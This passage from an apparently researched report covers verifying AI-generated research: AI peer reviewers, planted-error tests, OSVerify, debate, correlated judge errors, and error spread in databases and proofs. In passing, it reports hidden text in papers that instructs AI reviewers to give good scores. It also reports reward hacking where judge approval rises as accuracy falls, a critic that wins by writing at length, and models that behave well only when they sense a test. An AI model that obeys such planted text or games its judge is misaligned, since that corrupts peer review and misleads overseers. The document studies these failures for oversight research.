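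FARS had already checked its drafts for false references, overstated claims and numbers that didn't match the logs. The problems that people found had therefore survived one round of machine review. (Most of the human reviewers had some help from a language model too, mainly to summarise papers and polish their prose.)

Other automated reviewers agree with human decisions about as well as people agree with one another. In 2024 the developers of the AI Scientist tested its built-in reviewer on 500 ICLR papers. Its average accuracy across accepted and rejected papers was 65%, close to the 66% they calculated for human reviewers from the 2021 NeurIPS experiment. Matching human reviewers is a low standard, given how often the NeurIPS committees disagreed. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) argues that AI reviewers should be tested on whether they detect errors rather than on how closely they resemble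 people.

### Planted errors

To test error detection, researchers plant a known mistake in a paper and see whether the reviewer mentions it. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports such a test on 115 papers with one planted error each. The best system caught 27% of the errors, and the AI Scientist's newer reviewer caught 21%. Many of the missed errors were inconsistent numbers or confusions of cause and effect. The best system also noted some errors in its working log but left them out of the review.

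In another test, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), AI reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores, and described figures they had not seen. Giving them the figures slightly raised the scores they gave and made them worse at finding errors.

Detection rates depend heavily on which errors people plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. General-purpose AI models found the first set so easily that the test was useless, so the study made the errors subtler, partly by deleting key information. A missing control group is harder to notice than a wrong number because nothing on the page looks odd.

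That test didn't count false alarms, which matter because a reviewer that flags every sentence will catch every error. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and also ran twelve AI reviewers on clean copies. One of the twelve was their own system, SKEPTHICAL, which looks up cited papers, checks mathematics with computer algebra and recalculates numbers by running code. It was best at catching false citations in astrophysics papers, but on machine learning papers it did no better than the best single model, seemingly because the models had already learned that literature. Looking things up therefore helps most in fields that a model has learned less well.

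Papers can also be unsound throughout. *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that a panel of now outdated AI models accepted papers with fabricated results at rates of up to 82%, often after raising concerns about the papers' integrity. When the models raise such concerns, an editor who reads their comments is more likely to catch the problem than one who sorts papers by score.

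AI reviewers are already in use, whether or not conferences want them. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate by the AI-detection company Pangram Labs that AI wrote about 16,000 (21%) of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026. It also reports that some papers at another conference, ICML 2025, contained hidden text telling AI reviewers to give good scores. Experiments in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) show that current models are still vulnerable to this trick.

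### OSVerify

A machine reviewer can save experts time by removing bad claims before anyone reads them, leaving experts to judge the rest. OSVerify, which a Stanford group released in October 2026, does this for mathematical solutions that have no formal proof. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from the fact that true solutions to hard problems are rare, so a filter that rejected everything would be highly accurate but would lose every discovery. They therefore limit the share of valid solutions the filter may reject, such as to 5%, and try to reject as many invalid ones as possible within that limit.

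With *b*, *s* and *f* again standing for the base rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate, the number of solutions that experts must read for each valid one they find is

$$1+\frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,s}$$

The limit keeps *s* at 95% or more, so the aim is to reduce *f*.

OSVerify looks for errors and judges them in separate steps. It splits a solution into halves and then quarters. A language model, the proposer, examines the whole solution and each part. It is meant to list anything that might be wrong, so many of the possible errors it lists are mistaken or trivial. A second model call, the validator, receives the full solution with one possible error and classifies that error as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The validator runs 16 times for each possible error. A solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any possible error received, and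 OSVerify rejects the solution if that score reaches a threshold.

Judging a specific complaint is easier than judging a whole solution, just as confirming a typo that someone points out is easier than finding it in a long document. Nie and colleagues measured the difference with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad item is rated worse than a randomly chosen good one. The same model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on individual complaints.

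They tested OSVerify on 402 solutions whose validity was known, from three sets. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems. They used fairly weak models to imitate problems that are too hard for the reviewer to solve. For the baseline, they asked the same model 16 times whether the whole solution was right. The table shows the share of invalid solutions left for experts when at most 5% of valid ones are wrongly rejected, for gpt-oss-120b.

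| Test set | Invalid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 | 62% | 30% | 10% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 | 31% | 15% | 17% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 | 64% | 42% | 38% |

On average, OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer after the team trained the validator on examples of serious and harmless errors. If 1% of solutions were valid, experts using the Putnam100 filters would read about 65 solutions to find each valid one with voting, 32 with OSVerify and 12 with the trained version.

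Nie and colleagues measured the saving in solutions rather than hours of expert time. The saving in hours could be smaller, because the invalid solutions that pass machine review probably contain the subtlest errors and take the longest to check.

The thresholds for these figures also came from the same solutions used for testing, which makes the results look better than they should. In a fairer trial, the team set the threshold using 100 other valid Putnam solutions. OSVerify then rejected 45 of the 58 invalid solutions and 2 of the 50 valid ones (4%). With so few cases, the true rate of rejecting valid solutions could be as high as 14%. Voting at the same 5% target rejected no solutions.

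The group then used stronger models on current research. OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the main conclusions survived revision. It also found an error in a draft proof about the Manin constant, a quantity in number theory, that people had missed, as had other AI systems in 12 rounds of review. A machine critic can therefore help even specialists, but we can't tell from these cases how many errors it misses.

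### Agents that rerun the work

Rerunning a paper's code checks whether it produces the reported numbers. The benchmark CORE-Bench, which Princeton researchers introduced in 2024, gives an agent the code and data from a published paper and asks it to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the results. At first, the best agent completed 21% of the hardest tasks. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 95%, after the researchers corrected some faulty grading.

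Rebuilding a study from its description is much harder. In OpenAI's PaperBench, from April 2025, agents had to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, and the best earned 21% of the available marks. Doctoral-level researchers earned 41% on three of the papers after 48 hours of work. Newer agents are surely better, since models now do software tasks that take skilled people a day or more.

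When an agent fails to reproduce a result, the paper may be wrong or the agent may have made a mistake. A successful reproduction can mislead too. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, warn that generated code can run perfectly while implementing the wrong algorithm. Rerunning the code would expose invented numbers, but it would also repeat any flaw in the experiment's design. Badly designed experiments, such as those with unfair comparisons, were the most common integrity problem in the FARS papers, and 23% of the reviews mentioned them.

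### Two models and a judge

Debate is meant for claims that are too long or difficult for the judge to check alone. One model defends the claim, and its opponent picks a weak point. They argue about that point until they reach a question small enough for the judge to answer.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses an example to explain why one point can be enough. Alice, an AI system, has written a social science paper that relies on a statistical assumption. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most of the 99 papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the assumption fails this test, at most 49 do, so Alice must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Her opponent, Bob, then has about a 26% chance of exposing an error by picking one of the 66 at random. Eleven random picks raise the chance above 95%.

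If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, Bob wins the debate by showing that the argument is this fragile. They measure fragility with a number ρ, which is about 4 in the first case and 50 in the second. If Alice has to break each claim into smaller ones *d* times, random picks catch a false claim with probability at least

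$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}$$

With ρ = 4 and two levels, each debate would have a 1 in 16 chance of catching the error, so 47 debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking everything could take 9,801 (99 × 99) small questions. Li and colleagues also proved that no set of rules can do much better if the judge's answers are the only source of truth.

Their result doesn't help with arguments that need every step, such as proofs. A proof with 1,000 steps has ρ = 1,000, so picking steps at random is no better than reading the whole proof. Bob can still win quickly if he can see which step is wrong. But *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how Alice could split an easy question into pieces so difficult that Bob knows there is an error but can't find it. The theory also assumes that the judge answers the last small question correctly.

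In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technical topics before non-expert judges. The team led about half of the judges to start with a wrong belief. Reading a debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single model argue for one answer brought no improvement. The percentages are consistent with 92 judges, and with that number 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss. Combining several judges' votes and giving some more weight raised the share to 65.3%.

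AI judges gained less. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, and most other settings brought no comparable gain. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible reason from tests on programming and logic puzzles. A critic helped the judge in three of five pairs of models. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. A single critique brought nearly all the benefit, and extra rounds of argument added little.

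Debate can also make a model less likely to learn to fool its judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained a Google model on mathematics problems by rewarding solutions that a weaker model, the judge, approved. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while approval kept rising. When the team added a critic that was rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training with the answer key reached 77.3%. In early trials, the critic learned to win almost every time by writing at great length, so the team limited it to 150 words or fewer.

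### When reviewers miss the same errors

Two independent reviewers who each miss 10% of errors will both miss 1%, while two who always miss the same ones will both miss 10%. Between these extremes, if each misses a share *q* and their misses have correlation *r*, the share that both miss is

$$q^2+r\,q(1-q)$$

The table applies this to 10,000 claims of which 1% are true, assuming that the reviewers reject none of the true ones.

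| Correlation | Errors both miss | False claims accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 99 | 50% |
| 0.21 | 2.9% | 286 | 26% |
| 0.56 | 6.0% | 598 | 14% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 990 | 9% |

The two middle correlations are real measurements from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), which had AI judges choose the better of two responses when the right choice was known. Ten judges built from small open models had an average correlation of 0.21. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

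Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps very little. If *n* reviewers have an average correlation *r*, their average verdict is about as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

independent reviewers. For the three leading models this is 1.4, and at that correlation even a thousand models would count as fewer than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, obtained a similar result for nine models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. The nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. On 51 of 1,000 items all nine were wrong, when fewer than one such item would be expected by chance, and the panel did no better than its best member. (The "right" answer was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.)

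Better models may be worse at catching each other's errors, because they are more likely to make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models. On one multiple-choice test, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. Likely causes include similar training data and methods, but these studies don't establish which matters most.

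None of these tests used errors in scientific papers, where the correlation could be higher or lower. A laboratory can measure it by planting 500 errors in papers and counting how many both reviewers miss. If each reviewer misses 10%, both should miss about 5 of the same errors when their misses are independent, and about 30 when the correlation is 0.56. Experts need to repeat the test only when either model changes.

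Laboratories can also choose reviewers that fail in different ways. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. But the small models were much less accurate, so a mixed panel of 11 was right slightly less often than the three leading models alone. Checks that don't rely on a model's judgement are more promising. For example, a program that recalculates an average from the raw data can catch a wrong figure even if every language model finds it plausible.

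### Safety research done by AI

AI systems already write papers about making AI safe. FARS chose many of its own topics, most often AI safety and alignment (13 papers). People may rely on such work when deciding whether to release a model, so a false result could do far more harm than a weak paper on a topic like image recognition.

Some safety claims are easy to test. Kenton and colleagues claim that a critic keeps a model from fooling its judge, and anyone with similar models can test this by repeating the training and comparing the answers with a key. If a monitoring program is said to catch 95% of sabotage attempts, testers can plant attempts and count how many it catches.

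Other claims depend on argument. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because it has an answer key, but they want to use debate for tasks that have none, such as open-ended research. Experiments on mathematics problems can't show that debate will work for those tasks. Elasky and colleagues make a similar distinction about a published argument that training by debate could produce honest AI systems. They tested one of its assumptions, that debate gives a weak judge more accurate verdicts. They didn't test its assumptions that training will settle on honest behaviour and that models won't hide errors in tangled reasoning.

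The case for machine review is strongest where people can run an experiment. Most safety experiments consist of code, so agents can easily rerun them and try variations that the original system left out. Machine critics like OSVerify can also find mistakes that specialists overlook. Safety researchers who refuse this help and read everything themselves may fall behind the people and machines that are making AI more capable.

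The case against relying on machines is much stronger for claims that rest on argument. If every leading model finds the same bad argument convincing, approval from several of them is little evidence that it is sound, and no experiment will expose the mistake before people act on it. Developers might also train an automated researcher to win a reviewer's approval, and Kenton and colleagues showed how quickly approval and accuracy can diverge. Their experiment used a weaker model to judge a stronger one, as they expect developers to do when supervising future systems. Carro and colleagues found that weaker AI judges mostly failed to benefit from debate, so they warn against fully automated oversight.

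A further problem in safety research is that the reviewer may resemble the system under review. Suppose a model has learned to behave well only when it detects signs of a test. If a closely related model reviews the evidence that it is safe, the reviewer may have the same habit and a reason to overlook it. This risk is a reason to prefer an unrelated model or a person as the reviewer, even if it is unlikely.

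Filters like OSVerify need different settings for different kinds of safety claims. A filter that rejects 5% of true results is fine for ideas about better training methods, because someone will probably have the same idea again. It is a poor choice for warnings that a model is dangerous, because rejecting one true warning could be disastrous. When the claim is that a model is safe, accepting a false claim is the worse mistake, so claims that pass the filter should still go to a human reviewer before anyone accepts them.

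Here too, experts can save their time for the claims that matter most. Suppose agents produce 1,000 safety papers, machines rerun all the experiments, and 50 papers contain arguments that a company wants to cite to justify releasing a model. If two experts each spend ten hours on each of those 50, the review takes 1,000 hours, or half a year for one person.

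## Records, dependence and the spread of errors

The papers a company cites rely on earlier ones, so an expert can read all 50 carefully and still miss an error carried over from an earlier paper. Biologists have dealt with this problem since the 1990s, when software began filling databases with predicted functions for proteins that nobody had studied.

### Functions copied from protein to protein

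When a laboratory sequences a genome, software compares each new protein with those in a database and often copies the function listed for the closest match. That function may itself have been copied from another protein. If each copy has a 5% chance of introducing an error, a function copied six times in succession after the original experiment is right about 74% of the time.

In 2009 Alexandra Schnoes, Patricia Babbitt and colleagues measured how many errors had built up in protein databases. They chose 37 enzyme families whose reactions biochemists knew well. The families belonged to six superfamilies, which are groups of related enzymes that share some chemistry but catalyse different reactions, so software can easily confuse one enzyme with another. For each protein that a database assigned to one of the 37 families, the team checked whether its sequence was similar enough to those of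 known members and whether it had the amino acids that the reaction requires.

Swiss-Prot, where curators read the evidence for each entry, had almost no errors in most families. In the other three databases, GenBank NR, TrEMBL and KEGG, the average error rate ranged from 5% to 63% depending on the superfamily. In ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the assignments in at least one database were wrong. The error rate in GenBank NR rose between 1993 and 2005. In most of the mistakes, the entry named one particular reaction when the evidence showed only that the protein belonged to a superfamily.

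These rates don't apply to whole databases, because the team picked superfamilies in which mistakes are easy to make. The team also judged the proteins by their sequences, without testing them in a laboratory. In 2021, Elzbieta Rembeza and Martin Engqvist reported laboratory tests of one class of enzymes, the S-2-hydroxyacid oxidases. They screened 122 representative proteins and inferred that at least 78% of the sequences in the class were labelled with the wrong function.

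Databases now record more about how a function was assigned. The Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, attaches an evidence code to each assignment, so users can tell experimental findings from automatic predictions. Curators who infer a function from similarity to another protein are supposed to name that protein, which should have experimental evidence of its own, so that the inference is only one step from an experiment. At UniProt, which runs both Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, curators also write rules for whole protein families. Software applies these rules to millions of entries, so a single rule can prevent or create thousands of errors, depending on how good it is.

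A machine-learning program trained on existing entries can also learn their mistakes. In 2025 Valérie de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues re-examined about 450 functions that a neural network had predicted for proteins of the bacterium *E. coli*. They found that 135 were already in UniProt and that another 148 repeated the same narrow functions implausibly often, in some cases 12 times. The network's developers had tested three predictions in the laboratory. One of the three proteins showed the predicted activity, but it was about 10,000 times weaker than that of the enzyme known to do that job.

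### The arithmetic of dependence

A copied function depends on one earlier entry, while a theorem or an experimental conclusion usually depends on several earlier claims. If it needs *n* of them, and each is independently right with probability *p*, the chance that all of them hold is *p*ⁿ. For ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right,

$$0.95^{10}\approx0.60$$

To raise the chance to 95%, each of the ten claims would have to be about 99.5% likely to be right.

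The 60% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If the ten claims are either all right or all wrong, the chance that all ten are right is 95%. If no two can be wrong at once, the ten 5% risks add up and the chance is 50%. Every other pattern of errors gives a chance between 50% and 95%.

The risk of error is much higher in long chains. Suppose every claim rests on two earlier ones, all of them different, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right. A claim with three layers beneath it involves 15 claims, counting itself, and the chance that all are right is 46%. With five layers there are 63 claims, and the chance is 4%. Real fields do better because many results share the same foundations, which people have tested repeatedly.

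Checking the weakest claim first is worthwhile. If nine claims are each 99% likely to be right and the tenth is 70% likely, the chance that all ten are right is 64%. Confirming the tenth raises that chance to 91%, while confirming one of the others raises it only to 65%.

All these figures are chances that an argument holds. Its conclusion may still be true for another reason.

### Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions

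In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could tell whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for every equation. The question for fractions was still open. (The equation 2*x* = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in whole numbers, so the two questions are different.)

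One of the manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 argues that there is no algorithm for fractions either. Leech and colleagues noted that the 62-page manuscript depends on two other new results from the same release. Kozachinskiy, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) explain in *Why should ℤ be Diophantine in ℚ?* how the argument uses them. The first, a "2-converse" theorem, helps show that certain elliptic curves (curves such as *y*² = *x*³ − *x*) have the rational points the argument needs. The second, a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture, helps limit the size of the numbers involved.

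Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, adds that the Hilbert proof has no Lean version and that the Fontaine–Mazur manuscript depends on a preprint from August 2026. That makes four recent papers in the chain. If each had a 90% chance of being right, there would be a 66% chance that all four were right.

Mathematicians have checked only part of this chain. In *A rank-zero 2-converse to the Gross–Zagier and Kolyvagin theorem*, Burungale and Tian (2026) followed OpenAI's approach but proved every step themselves. They covered many curves of rank zero, which have only finitely many rational points, and left the other cases for later. The Hilbert argument uses the 2-converse to produce rational points, so it probably needs one of those other cases. Burungale and Tian also found OpenAI's manuscripts hard to read, and say several colleagues did too. Nobody seems to have published a similar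 check of the Fontaine–Mazur result. In *On Hilbert's tenth problem for number fields*, Pasten and Vidaux (2026) wrote on 19 November that, as far as they knew, the Hilbert proof itself was "yet to be verified".

By then, Bhargava and Burungale (2026), in *A Diophantine definition of ℤ in ℚ*, had taken inspiration from OpenAI's proof but replaced the two unchecked results with theorems from earlier human work. They also proved something stronger, that there is a polynomial equation with a parameter *q* that has a solution in fractions exactly when *q* is a whole number. By adding this equation for each unknown, anyone with an algorithm for fractions could also decide whether any polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which no algorithm can do. Pasten and Vidaux think it is safe to assume this proof is complete (the version they cite lists only Burungale as its author). The answer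 to Hilbert's question for fractions is therefore no, whether or not OpenAI's chain of papers holds.

A new proof of a theorem doesn't automatically support every result built on earlier proofs. Sun (2026), in *38 unknowns for Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals*, credits OpenAI with solving the problem and shows that no algorithm works even for equations with 38 unknowns. *ℤ is diophantine over ℚ with 26 unknowns* (2026) picks out the whole numbers using 26 unknowns and relies on several results from an AI-generated manuscript by Glazer, which Pasten and Vidaux report is still being verified. The numbers 38 and 26 come from the details of a construction, so a different proof of the main theorem may not support them.

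Kozachinskiy and colleagues handled dependence more openly. Their theorem explicitly assumes three named conjectures, so if one turns out to be false, readers will know at once that the proof no longer works. Dependence is also much less worrying when Lean has checked the earlier result. Leech and colleagues found that four other papers in OpenAI's release cite the release's theorem on the zeros of the zeta function, which has a formal proof. Those papers may contain their own errors, but they are very unlikely to inherit one from that theorem.

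### A system that learns from its own discoveries

An error can also spread through a system's training. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, analyse a system that generates candidate claims, checks them, stores the ones it accepts and then trains on the store. In each round, a share *M* of the candidates are true and new, a share *U* are false, and the rest repeat truths the system has already found. The checker accepts a share *r* of the new truths and a share *δ* of the false claims. When repeats within a round are rare, the false share of what the system newly accepts is about

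$$\frac{\delta U}{rM+\delta U}$$

Precision is calculated as before, except that a truth counts only the first time the system finds it. As the easy discoveries run out, *M* shrinks, and a checker that used to be good enough no longer is. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. The table shows this effect for a checker that accepts 90% of new truths and 1% of false claims, when half of all candidates are false.

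| New truths among candidates | New truths accepted per 1,000 candidates | False claims accepted per 1,000 | False share | False-positive rate needed for a 10% false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 180 | 5 | 3% | 4% |
| 2% | 18 | 5 | 22% | 0.4% |
| 0.2% | 1.8 | 5 | 74% | 0.04% |

Retraining can make this worse. If training keeps favouring accepted claims and nothing pulls the system back towards its original behaviour, its preference for them over undiscovered truths grows exponentially. A preference that grows by 10% a round grows about 117-fold in 50 rounds. Some truths may then never appear, while a false claim that the checker accepted early can keep coming back. Avestimehr and colleagues prove that anchoring the system to a fixed source, such as its original training data, limits this drift, but anchoring doesn't remove false claims already in the store.

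The model is much simpler than real science. Its account of retraining isn't meant to represent everything that happens when a neural network learns. The contamination formula assumes less, but it still requires the checker to judge each candidate independently. It also counts a false claim every time the system accepts it, so one mistake repeated 100 times counts as 100. The basic loop never removes anything from the store, whereas scientists retract papers and correct databases. New instruments and new questions can also raise *M* again.

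The trap matters least for formal proofs, because proof checkers almost never accept a false one. Protein databases fit the model better, since the easy functions were entered first and prediction programs train on earlier entries. Schnoes and colleagues found a rising error rate, as the model predicts, but simple copying of errors could also explain the rise.

### Records that make correction possible

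To correct a claim after people have accepted it, someone has to find out how it arose. Different records help with different parts of that job.

| Record | What people can do with it |
|---|---|
| Data | Analyse the measurements again, as A-Lab's critics did |
| Code | Look for programming errors and count the statistical tests |
| Random seeds | Repeat a run that uses random numbers and get the same result |
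| Execution traces | See each step an agent took, including steps the paper leaves out |
| Failed attempts | Estimate how often the system succeeds |
| Links between claims | Find everything that relies on a claim that has failed |

A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random numbers. Training the same neural network with different seeds gives slightly different scores. The best score from many runs is partly luck, and readers can see how much if they have the seeds and scores of all the runs. Records of an agent's work need more detail, because the same prompt can produce different actions each time and the company that provides the model may later withdraw it. A trace of the original run may then be the only evidence of what the agent did.

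Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined which of these records developers release. They screened 125 candidate works and analysed 24 runnable systems in detail, most of them for research in computing and AI. Of the 24 systems, 83% came with code, but only 38% with the seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run. Only 38% reported any method for checking whether a result was new.

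Ding and colleagues warn that these rates show only a general direction. Two people coded the systems, and they agreed less often about autonomy, checks on novelty and the selection of results than about which files the developers had released. The figure for seeds and traces is therefore more reliable than the one for novelty. The sample is also small, since 38% of the 24 systems is only nine.

The survey also considered nine systems that use the results of one experiment to choose the next. Ding and colleagues judged that only one had its results validated externally while it ran, and that system predates large language models. Seven others reran their own tests, and the developers of the ninth claimed validation without an external check.

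Records of failure are also scarce in mathematics. Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the October proofs came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. For the rest, readers can't tell how many arguments failed before the published one, or why.

### When later use reveals an error

Later work exposes an error in a claim when its results depend on whether the claim is true. In 2001 Geoffrey Chang and a colleague at the Scripps Research Institute published the structure of MsbA, a protein that moves molecules across the membranes of bacteria. In 2006 Roger Dawson and Kaspar Locher in Zurich published the structure of a related protein, which looked very different. Chang then discovered that a program his laboratory used had swapped two columns of data, which turned the structure into its mirror image. The same program had affected other structures, and the team retracted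 five papers.

The error lasted five years even though hundreds of papers cited the MsbA structure. Some biochemists had results that contradicted it, but one of them, David Clarke of the University of Toronto, had trouble getting his into journals. Reviewers often assume that a new result is wrong when it conflicts with an accepted one.

Suppose people use a claim *u* times a year, and each use has a chance *h* of exposing an error. The average wait before someone finds the error is

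$$\frac{1}{uh}\text{ years}$$

If *h* is 2%, an error lasts about a year on average in a claim that people use 50 times a year, and about a century in one that they use once every two years. Most entries in a protein database are closer to the second case.

Heavy use doesn't help if *h* is close to zero. Papers that assume OpenAI's 2-converse and derive new results from it don't test the 2-converse, however many appear. A wrong protein function can go unnoticed in a study that only counts how many enzymes of each type a bacterium has, because one mistake barely changes the counts. AI systems can use a claim far more often than people, but this will expose more errors only if some of those uses can fail.

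Rewriting a proof is one way of using it that can reveal errors, because the writer has to follow every step. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say that OpenAI's write-ups can be hard to understand and can have incomplete citations, and they invite mathematicians, students and enthusiasts to improve them. This work probably finds gaps that readers who only want the theorem would skip. But each manuscript takes time to rewrite, so volunteers will have to choose which ones to work on.

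Withdrawing a claim doesn't remove it from later work. Jodi Schneider and colleagues tracked citations to a fraudulent clinical trial of omega-3 supplements for lung disease, which a journal had retracted in 2008. They reported in 2020 that 107 of the 112 papers citing it after that hadn't properly disclosed the retraction.

Recorded links between claims would make this much easier to fix. Suppose that one of 10,000 claims fails, five others rely on it directly, five more rely on each of those, and another five rely on each of those in turn. Experts would then need to recheck 155 claims. If the links are in a database, software can list those claims immediately, and an expert spending ten minutes on each can make a first pass in about 26 hours. Without links, someone would have to look through all 10,000 claims, which would take about 1,700 hours at the same pace. Some of the 155 will survive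 because another argument supports them, as the answer to Hilbert's question did.
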